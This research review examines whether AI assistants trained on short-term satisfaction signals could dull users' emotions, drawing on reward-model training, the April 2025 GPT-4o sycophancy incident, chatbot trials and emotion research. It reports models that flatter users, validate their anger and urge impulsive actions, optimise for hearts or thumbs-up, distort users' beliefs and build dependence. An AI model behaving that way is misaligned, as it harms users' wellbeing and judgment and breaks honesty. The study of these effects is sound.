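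Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would leave the prediction unchanged. The score therefore ranks replies to the same message but doesn't measure how the user is doing. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations received systematically lower scores, so scores weren't comparable between conversations. The reward model also predicts preferences imperfectly. After several rounds of training, its predictions matched about 75% of annotators' choices when they judged saved conversations, and 65% when they chatted with the character themselves.

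Meta then trained the chat model to score higher, and repeated the whole cycle for 15 versions.

### Where time drops out

The reward model scores a proposed reply using only the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the reply itself. During reinforcement learning, Meta held the earlier conversation fixed and optimized only the final reply, so nothing that happened afterwards, not even the user's next message, affected the score.

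A user who has quarrelled with her sister might ask an assistant whether to send an angry message. The assistant could tell her she is right to be furious, or suggest waiting until tomorrow. An annotator can judge which reply is more engaging, but can't tell whether the sisters will still be speaking in a month.

*RLHS* (2025) describes the same gap in chatbots that advise customers. Users rate the advice before they know whether their decision will turn out well, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the decision and collecting the rating then. That could work for a purchase that soon proves unsuitable, but it would be much harder to simulate whether someone will enjoy choir practice less after six months of soothing conversations.

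### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a satisfaction signal involved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

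OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

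Suppose a frank reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs count for a fifth as much as the primary signal, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.66. If they count for half as much, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.85, even though the primary signal has not changed.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a prepared set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The live comparison relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage,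 so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault that came partly from training on thumbs ratings.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company later said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

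This case shows that a model can please users in the short term while serving them badly. It is weaker evidence for blunting, because a model that fuels anger strengthens a user's response to a bad event instead of dulling it. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

### Hearts, thanks and other reactions

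Meta tested one such signal more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

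In live tests, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with the lower heart weight than to the version with none, and 28% more to the version with the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Weighting hearts too heavily could also make a model repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people tend to give hearts when saying goodbye.

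Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict them favoured flattery. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the concrete answer that followed. The predictions depended too much on users' apparent satisfaction earlier in the conversation, so a reply could score well because the user was already happy. Meta therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose examples for the characters to imitate, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Even so, the share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. More positive replies don't necessarily improve users' moods.

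Most users never press a feedback button, so some newer systems infer satisfaction from what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) rates these messages from 1 to 5. "Okay, next question" normally counts as a 3, and only explicit satisfaction earns a 5. A chatbot trained on this scale would gain nothing by making people less enthusiastic, because it would lose the highest scores.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a cruder method to adjust what an assistant remembers about each user. Words such as "thanks" raise a score and words such as "redo" lower it. The system then compares the score with the user's running average, which is sensible because people differ in how often they thank a chatbot. But if someone's messages became flatter over several months, their average would fall too, and each flat message would look normal.

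### Ratings of conversations that weaken judgment

People can also give high ratings to conversations that leave them less able to judge for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Some people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send Claude's wording almost unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

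The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. For example, some users who had sent a message drafted by Claude returned to say that it had not sounded like them and that they regretted it. Among these conversations, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. But ratings remained above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because those users had not noticed.

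Blunting could go unnoticed in the same way. The man on sertraline who thought he probably neglected to notice his emotions would have had no reason to rate the drug poorly.

These ratings are limited because users chose which conversations to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly by this score did not substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment. Training on raw thumbs-ups might therefore encourage such replies, while selecting by this reward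 model's scores did not discourage them. The study did not measure how strongly anyone felt.

### The lesson of recommender systems

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that these problems all arise because developers assume that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them over time. Users feel comfort during the conversation, so their ratings reflect it. Dependence, or a lower tolerance for disagreement, would build up over many conversations and might not affect any single rating. The team thinks Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, has much the same weakness because it still generally judges one reply at a time.

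They compare chatbots with recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos for social media users. Early versions maximized clicks, views and likes. Researchers and companies later recognized that these often did not match users' longer-term interests, and turned to measures such as retention, or whether people keep coming back. But people also come back to things that harm them, so measuring over a longer period did not solve the problem.

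Meta's chatbot research has taken a similar approach. Nie and colleagues judged new characters by whether they increased engagement in seven-day tests, and seven of the eight versions released to the public increased it. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Neither measure would detect blunting. In Goodwin's survey, some long-term antidepressant users reported blunting, and a retention measure would count them as successes because they kept taking the drugs.

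Denton and colleagues suggest that long use of AI may cause "affective flattening", as people adapt how they express emotion to an agreeable machine. This is close to blunting, although it concerns expression more than feeling, and they cite no study showing that it happens. They also warn that systems may keep people in states of high arousal to hold their attention, which would have the opposite effect. Their argument gives good reason to think that short-term feedback leaves long-term effects unchecked, but we can't tell from it whether people would end up numb or agitated. They accept that training isn't the only cause of such harms, and that overriding users' preferences for the sake of their long-term welfare risks being paternalistic.

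### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

A sentiment signal seems more likely to encourage blunting, because it directly rewards a change in feeling. In *RLVER*, researchers at Tencent told a chatbot to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. They wrote 500 scenarios on topics such as academic stress and conflict with other people. A second language model played the friend, and the friend's emotion score after at most ten turns set the reward.

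The chatbot's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The same language model normally played the friend in both training and testing, so some of this gain may be skill at getting good reactions from that particular model.

During training, the chatbot offered much more praise and empathy, while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. The researchers saw this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. In the best-scoring version, the little advice that remained began to improve the simulated friend's mood instead of worsening it. Empathy may be what a person needs after a bereavement, but someone facing eviction can feel better after ten turns and still be facing eviction. The simulation doesn't cover what happens to the friend after the conversation.

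The choice of simulated user also affects what the chatbot learns. The researchers tried a harder version of the friend, who revealed fewer feelings and accepted only 33% of the chatbot's approaches, compared with 52% for the usual friend. The chatbot trained with the harder friend did worse, scoring 66.4 on the original test. So developers have a reason to train on people who are open about their feelings and easy to comfort, though an emotionally blunted person might well be neither.

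A mood reward can also encourage practical help if the simulated user wants it. In one *EIBench* (2026) example, a customer demanded a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the shop allowed refunds only within 14 days. An untrained model repeated the policy until the customer became angrier, and received a reward of −0.81. The trained model acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a solution within the policy, for a reward of +0.38. Other emotional-support systems still rely on comparisons between replies. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), for example, fits a reward model to pairs of preferred and rejected replies, much as Meta did.

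### When less joy means a better score

A simulated friend who lasts only ten turns can't become numb over months. But suppose an assistant did dampen many real people's reactions to events, and its developers trained it on those people's moods. Whether the mood score would reward the dampening depends on how the developers calculated it.

Suppose a person with a baseline of 0 has one good event worth +4 and one bad event worth −6, so their average feeling is −1. If both responses halve, to +2 and −3, the average rises to −0.5 even though their joy has halved. For someone whose events are worth +6 and −4, the same change lowers the average from +1 to +0.5, but a score that counts only negative feeling improves from −4 to −2. The table compares these results with selective relief. All the numbers are illustrative.

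| Events and score | Full response | Both responses halved | Only bad response halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −6, average feeling | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| +6 and −4, average feeling | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| +6 and −4, negative feeling only | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| +6 and −4, average when four of five readings follow the bad event | −2 | −1 | −0.4 |

The last row shows why it matters when developers measure mood. If *p* is the share of readings that follow the bad event, the average reading for the person with the better life is

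6 × (1 − *p*) − 4 × *p* = 6 − 10*p*

Halving both responses halves this number. That lowers the score when the number is positive but raises it when the number is negative, as it is whenever *p* is above 0.6. An assistant that mostly met this person after bad events would therefore get a better score by dulling all their feelings, even though the person would be worse off overall.

People often open a chat because they are distressed. Sharma and colleagues found that people in severe crises turned to Claude, including some who had good support from others. Only about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, so a general assistant's sentiment readings might not be skewed much toward bad days. An emotional support app would probably take most of its readings on such days.

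A score based on how much mood improves during each chat would create a different incentive. Someone who arrives at −4 and leaves at 0 gains four points. If earlier chats had halved their reactions, they would arrive at −2 and gain only two points by returning to 0. Developers who followed the same person across chats would see the score fall if the dampening lasted.

Dulling both good and bad feelings can raise a person's average mood, but easing only the bad ones raises it more. Training on average mood would therefore favour an assistant that eased distress and left joy alone, if it could find a way to do so. A score that counts only negative feeling would be the same whether or not joy was dulled too, so training on it would do nothing to protect joy. Whether joy would then fade depends on how soothing conversations affect people's feelings.

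## How could conversation flatten feeling, and where does the drug comparison fail?

Conversation doesn't act directly on serotonin or dopamine receptors. If talking to an assistant flattened feeling, it would have to do so by changing how people deal with their troubles, what they avoid, how they express themselves or what they expect of other people. Researchers could test each of these four possibilities.

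### Relief that comes too early

Someone who snaps at her sister feels bad, which gives her a reason to apologize and to hold back next time. If she opens a chat within minutes and the assistant soothes the bad feeling away, she may neither apologize nor learn. In the learning model, with a learning rate of 0.2, a felt outcome of −1 lowers her expected value of snapping from 0 to −0.2. If the chat softens the felt outcome to −0.3 before she learns from it, the expected value falls only to −0.06. The quarrels continue, and the sisters have fewer good times together.

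Some evidence supports the first step. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, reports that venting to a chatbot reduced young adults' negative feelings more when their arousal was medium to high. The later steps are less certain. *Emotion Regulation Questionnaire-Adapted and Individual Differences in Emotion Regulation* notes that reinterpreting a situation can do harm when the stress is high but controllable, presumably because the person would do better to change the situation. But Gross and John (2003) found that people who habitually reinterpreted events felt more in charge of their surroundings (a standardized coefficient of 0.41), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that calming down makes people passive. A calmer person may also write a better apology.

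Researchers could test this route by randomly assigning people to tell an assistant about a setback either at once or a day later. If the route is real, those who talk at once should solve fewer problems and repeat more of their mistakes than those who wait. The delay should make no such difference to troubles that nobody can change, such as a bereavement. If both groups patch up just as many quarrels, the route is wrong. Even if the prediction held, the relief would be selective, with a practical downside. The sisters might meet less often, but they could still enjoy a good evening together as much as ever.

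### Reassurance that becomes avoidance

A worried man might ask an assistant whether a friend's curt message meant the friend was annoyed. The answer relieves him, which makes him more likely to ask again. But he never discovers that he could have tolerated the doubt, so the next curt message worries him just as much. Eventually he may avoid parties and dates because they set off the same worry, and miss the pleasure they would have given him.

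Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that socially anxious people may come to prefer chatbots because chatting carries no risk of rejection, and that this could slow their recovery. They have not measured whether this happens. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes one user who felt that relying on character chatbots led them to avoid real connections, and another who described "immediate gratification" and hours of use. But a third said a chatbot helped them think through worries by offering a different perspective, which sounds more like facing a worry than avoiding it.

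Research on avoidance in daily life is thin. In *Relations between emotion regulation strategies and affect in daily life*, Boemo, Nieto and colleagues (2022) pooled studies that repeatedly asked people about their feelings and how they handled them. One study linked avoidance to less positive affect at the time, a second found no significant link, and a third linked it to more negative affect the next day. If reassurance from an assistant works like avoidance, users should therefore become more distressed rather than numb.

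Denton and colleagues suggest that users may become less able to tolerate delayed reassurance. To test this, researchers could let some people use an assistant for reassurance for several weeks, then make it unavailable for two days. If these people have become avoidant, they should be more anxious than a comparison group when a worry comes up, and should turn down more invitations. If they cope as well and go out as often as the comparison group, the suggestion is wrong. A person with emotional blunting would probably mind the interruption less than other people.

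### Adapting to an even-tempered partner

People often adopt the tone of whoever they are talking to. A user who spends hours with a calm, agreeable assistant might begin to write more evenly, then talk to friends the same way, and eventually feel less because they express less. Denton and colleagues warn about this "affective flattening."

The suggestion is conjecture because no study supports it. The paper adds no new data either, and its table of long-term risks to emotional well-being includes dependency, lower resilience and a more volatile public mood, but not flattening.

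There is limited evidence on the separate steps. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' ratings of their own mood. This supports the idea that tone spreads from chatbot to user, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or reaches other relationships. Researchers could study the spread to other relationships with a method from *How Human is AI?* (2026), which compared the tone of emails people wrote to a coworker after praising ChatGPT, blaming it or expressing anger while working with it.

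There is more evidence that showing a feeling less changes the feeling itself, but the effect differs for good and bad feelings. *Regulation of positive and negative emotion* reports that people in experiments feel a pleasant emotion less when they hide it, but feel an unpleasant one just as much, or even more on some measures. *Habitual Expressive Suppression of Positive, but not Negative, Emotions* (Yu, Haase and Chang, 2023) found a similar difference among more than 1,300 people in Taiwan and the United States. Those who habitually hid positive emotions had lower well-being, but hiding negative emotions made no consistent difference. A user who learned to hide every feeling might therefore lose joy and keep the distress, which would be closer to anhedonia than to blunting. Drifting into a calmer style may also have weaker effects than deliberately hiding a feeling.

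Assistants are also not always even-tempered. Meta's chatbot became "bubbly" when its developers rewarded responses that users were predicted to react to with a heart, and users who adapted to that tone would presumably express more enthusiasm.

Researchers could test whether adapting to an assistant's even tone weakens people's feelings by giving them either an even-toned or a more expressive version of the same assistant for two months. If it does, people with the even-toned version should first write flatter messages to friends and later feel less. If their messages don't change, or their feelings weaken first, adapted expression isn't the cause.

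### When other company seems dull

An assistant can reply at once, at any hour, without needing anything in return. If users come to expect this from everyone, ordinary conversation may disappoint them. Suppose someone expects an evening with a friend to have a value of 0.5 and it turns out to be worth 0.6. The prediction error is +0.1, a small pleasant surprise. If months of talking with an understanding assistant have raised their expectation to 0.8, the same evening produces an error of −0.2. This assumes that people carry expectations over from an assistant to a friend, which they may not do if they see the two as different kinds of company.

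*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that because friends are sometimes busy or distracted, an assistant that always responds well may make people less willing to go back to human support. It describes a month-long trial in which preferences moved in that direction. But someone may prefer to confide in an assistant because it is available at three in the morning and still enjoy seeing friends as much as before.

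The contrast should affect only the experiences that people compare with the assistant. After several weeks, users should enjoy conversations with friends less than a comparison group does, but enjoy food and music just as much. They should also find an awkward conversation more annoying, because it falls further below what they expect. The contrast explanation is incomplete if users also enjoy food and music less, and wrong if they enjoy conversations with friends as much as ever.

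Of the four routes, only adapted expression could plausibly weaken both good and bad feelings, and the experiments on hiding emotion suggest that it would mostly weaken good ones.

### Hiding feelings and reinterpreting events

The comparison with drugs also depends on how conversation relieves distress. Gross and John studied two common ways of managing emotion. Suppression means hiding the outward signs of a feeling, which their questionnaire measures with statements such as "I keep my emotions to myself". Reappraisal means reinterpreting an event to change its emotional effect, as when someone thinks about a stressful situation in a way that helps them stay calm.

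In one of their studies, 49 students reported how they managed their emotions and how they generally felt. Boemo and colleagues later pooled daily diary studies, using nine for the link between reappraisal and positive affect and seven to fourteen for each of the other links. In the table, a positive number means that people who used the strategy more, or used it on a given day, tended to have more of that feeling. The first two rows show standardized regression coefficients, and the last two show correlations.

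| | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal, Gross and John | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| Suppression, Gross and John | −0.33 | 0.39 |
| Reappraisal, Boemo and colleagues | 0.42 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Suppression, Boemo and colleagues | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.55 |

Reappraisal was associated with more positive affect in both sets of results. In the diary studies, it was also associated with more positive affect the next day (0.34), after controlling for how people already felt, so the association isn't just because cheerful people reappraise more. The link between suppression and low positive affect is less certain, perhaps because the diary studies defined suppression more broadly, to include pushing away unwanted thoughts. They may also have combined hiding joy with hiding distress, which the later experiments and surveys suggest have different effects.

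Reappraisal may relieve distress even though it had almost no link with negative affect in the diary studies. *Childhood maltreatment and emotion regulation in everyday life* found that people reappraised more when they felt worse, probably because they had more to reappraise. Same-day records can therefore hide any benefit of reappraisal, just as a survey could hide the benefit of painkillers because people take them when they have headaches. The same study found more suppression at moments of higher positive affect, perhaps because people can only hide joy when they feel it.

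The equation for felt response shows why reappraisal need not dull joy. Reappraisal changes *v*, the value of a particular event, without changing either gain. If someone with a baseline of 5 and gains of 1 loses a contract, and the loss is worth −3 to them, they feel 2. If they come to see the loss as an escape from a difficult client, its value might rise to −1 and their feeling to 4. A concert worth +3 the next evening would still take them to 8. If a drug had halved both gains, the concert would take them only to 6.5.

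An assistant that encourages reappraisal could therefore relieve bad feelings without dulling good ones, which many SSRI users would probably welcome. It would cause trouble if it also put good news into perspective, for example by reminding someone who had just won a contract that most contracts end. Repeated often enough, such advice could reduce how much people value good events.

It's unclear how much assistants encourage reappraisal. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and identified validation, reflective prompting and companionship as ways chatbots gave support. Reflective prompting can help someone see a lost contract differently. Validation may comfort them without changing what the loss means, and agreeing that the client behaved monstrously could make the loss feel worse. Reddit users aren't typical of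 everyone who uses AI, so the study can't show which kind of support is most common.

Research on reappraisal mostly measures how good people feel on average, not how strongly they react to events, so it can't rule out that reappraisal weakens people's reactions even as it improves their average mood. The benefits also vary between groups. *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025), which combined 249 articles covering about 150,000 people, found that reappraisal was more helpful in cultures that tolerate uncertainty, and that suppression was more harmful in younger samples. A conversational style that protects joy in one country might work less well in another.

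### Joy after talking therapy

A direct comparison doesn't support the idea that drugs dull joy while talking preserves it. Dunn, German and colleagues, in *Changes in positive and negative affect during pharmacological treatment and cognitive therapy*, reanalysed a trial in which 120 depressed patients took medication based on the SSRI paroxetine and 60 had cognitive therapy, which teaches people to question negative thoughts. Both treatments lasted 16 weeks. The researchers measured how far patients' feelings differed from those of the general population, in standard deviations.

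Before treatment, patients averaged 1.98 below the population mean on positive affect and 1.36 above it on negative affect. By the end, negative affect was normal (0.08 below the mean), but positive affect was still 0.77 below. The two treatments did not differ significantly on either measure. A larger trial of medication with and without cognitive therapy also found that positive affect recovered less than negative affect.

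Positive affect rose on paroxetine, which is further evidence against the idea that SSRIs generally remove joy. The results also show that people can finish a course of talking therapy with normal levels of distress but too little joy. If a depressed person felt calm but joyless after months with an assistant, the assistant would not necessarily be responsible, because depression had reduced patients' joy more than it had raised their distress, and treatment had improved joy less. Dunn and colleagues note that most of the time in cognitive therapy goes to negative thoughts, and an assistant that discussed only people's problems might leave the same gap.

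The trial can't show whether paroxetine blunted emotions in a minority of patients. It measured average feelings over the past week, not reactions to particular events, and a modest difference between treatments could easily go undetected in a group of 60.

One finding about chatbots is similarly hard to interpret. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* cites a review that found "lessened emotional sensitivity" among the apparent benefits of relationships with AI. This could be selective relief, in which people become less sensitive only to slights and setbacks. But if they also became less sensitive to kindness and good news, it would be common dampening, which is not clearly a benefit.

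### A daily pill and an occasional conversation

A person who takes an SSRI every day has the drug in their body all day, so it can affect their response to events they never mention to anyone, such as hearing their daughter sing. An assistant mainly affects the events that people bring to it. In the trial that Shi and colleagues describe, people talked to ChatGPT for only five minutes a day, or about half of one percent of their waking hours. Some people talk to chatbots for hours, and a conversation can have lasting effects if it changes what someone believes or does. But those effects depend on what the user understands and remembers, and the user can reject an assistant's interpretation of a quarrel. A D2 blocker blocks dopamine receptors whether or not the patient agrees with it.

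A pill's dose is a fixed number of milligrams, but the dose of a conversation is much harder to define. Five minutes with an assistant might include a recipe, a joke or an account of a divorce, so neither minutes nor messages make a good unit. Without one, it is hard to test whether more exposure causes more blunting, or to tell someone how far to cut down.

A patient on an SSRI normally has a prescriber who can ask about side effects and lower the dose. Most assistant users have nobody in that role, and many never decided to seek emotional support from it. Shi and colleagues describe how a request for help with a tense email can turn into a conversation about the coworker who provoked it. They estimate that about 3% of interactions with general-purpose assistants involve emotional support, and cite a survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for it. So if an assistant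 had a side effect that built up slowly, even one milder than a drug's, it could go unnoticed for longer.

An assistant has an advantage over a drug because it can adjust its response to each piece of news. It can comfort someone about a failed exam and, a sentence later, respond enthusiastically to a friend's engagement. But it can respond to good news only if the user mentions it. In the study of everyday life after childhood maltreatment, people felt better at moments when they were savoring good experiences. An assistant has little chance to help with that if someone opens a chat only on bad days.

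## What happens to mood and the desire for contact over weeks of AI use?

A person who depends on an AI assistant would miss it if it disappeared, perhaps even after they had stopped enjoying it, whereas an emotionally blunted person probably wouldn't mind much. Several trials have followed people through weeks of AI conversation and recorded how much they liked the assistant, how they felt after talking to it and whether they wanted more. None used a blunting questionnaire, but their results help distinguish numbness from dependence and from the ordinary fading of novelty.

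### How a steering vector sets the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of these trials. The researchers varied how much an assistant behaved like a friend, as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. Their relationship-seeking AI made jokes, displayed emotion, described experiences it could not have had, confided in users and showed a personal interest in them.

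A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before producing a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = activations + *λ* × *v*

Here *v* is the vector and *λ* is the dose. At a dose of 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 the whole vector is added, and at −1 it is subtracted. To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly and an impersonal reply to the same conversation. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal ones more likely. They then applied *v* to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the assistant steadily friendlier as the dose rose, and its replies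 remained coherent.

Researchers could instruct an assistant to be friendly, but users can undo the instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that had only been instructed moved by about 4 points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but people given a friendlier assistant probably also had a more flattering one, so the results can't separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

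The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. They talked with the assistant at one of the five doses for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy. Half had an assistant that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and no further contact with the assistant before a follow-up survey about a month later.

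Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to doses and topics within each trial, but did not randomly assign them to the single-session trial or the month-long one. Comparisons between doses are therefore much stronger evidence than comparisons between one session and a month of sessions. Neither trial had a group that reported its mood every day without talking to an AI.

### Liking fades, but not for every assistant

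After each conversation, people rated how engaging and helpful the assistant was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People found both kinds equally helpful, both at the start and later.

Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 a session, or nearly 4 points. The rise therefore narrowed the gap at least as much as the fall did. If weeks of AI conversation generally reduced people's capacity for enjoyment, ratings of both should have fallen. Friendly assistants alone could still have had this effect, but habituation is a simpler explanation.

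The learning model from the drug studies shows how habituation can occur without blunting. Suppose a user expects a conversation to be worth 0.5, but every conversation is worth 0.8. The first is a pleasant surprise, with a prediction error of +0.3. With a learning rate of 0.2, the error falls to about +0.1 by the sixth conversation and almost to zero by the twentieth. The user has learned what to expect, but unexpected good news from a friend would please them as much as ever, whereas a blunted user would react less to that news too.

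Emotional conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. At first, people who discussed their own lives found the assistant 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did, but the difference averaged over the month was not significant. Whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, also found that changes in how close people felt to an AI depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization.

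People liked a friendliness dose of 0.5 most, and the full dose put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like their assistant at a dose of about 0.3, so commercial assistants were already close to the dose people liked most. Developers who rely on ratings of single conversations will tend to overestimate how much people will like a friendly assistant after a month.

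### Wanting more and liking less

Every Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster at higher ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less connected to the assistant and less understood by it, especially at higher doses.

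Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant for good. This changed what the question meant, so the increase may overstate how much attachment grew. The difference between doses is more reliable because everyone faced the same loss.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in people's behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some goodbyes may have been politeness or curiosity, since people who used the coldest version also said goodbye often, and relationship-seeking AI did not significantly raise the rate overall. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version,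 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

After a month with relationship-seeking AI, people rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people given colder versions did. A single session had no significant effect on this rating a month later.

Liking and wanting can move in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues used separation distress as a measure of wanting, and classified each person by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

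| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23% who wanted the assistant more while liking it less as showing early signs of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. One more person also showed it for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version rather than policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

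The 23% is not a rate of addiction. The classification used only the direction of change, so a tiny rise in wanting counted as much as a large one, and the last week probably pushed many people's wanting upward. The reported ratios also imply that about 18% of people who debated policy with a cold assistant showed the same pattern, compared with about 27% of those who discussed emotional topics with a friendly one. That difference of 9 percentage points is better evidence of the effect of friendly, emotional conversations than the overall 23%.

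This pattern is almost the opposite of drug-induced apathy. Haloperidol made people less willing to work for rewards they apparently still valued, whereas some of these users became sadder about losing the assistant even as they enjoyed it less. Their distress at parting suggests dependence and is hard to reconcile with general numbness. But someone could still become attached to an assistant while growing numb toward other people.

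### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, which measured dependence more directly. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analyzed results from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent socializing, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or hard-to-control use.

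Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Both coefficients were 0.02, on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socializing. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the changes could have come from holidays or the season instead.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), less social (−0.05) and more dependent on it (0.10). The analysis controlled for where they started on each measure. But people chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and also use ChatGPT more. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5 after the first week.

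For the same amount of daily use, people given either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This comparison may make voice look safer than it is, because it leaves out any harm a voice does by making people talk for longer. The expressive voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and people who used the AI for longer tended to be more dependent.

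In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study whether people would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

| Topic of daily conversations | Change in share choosing AI | Change in share choosing a human |
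|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Freely chosen | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |

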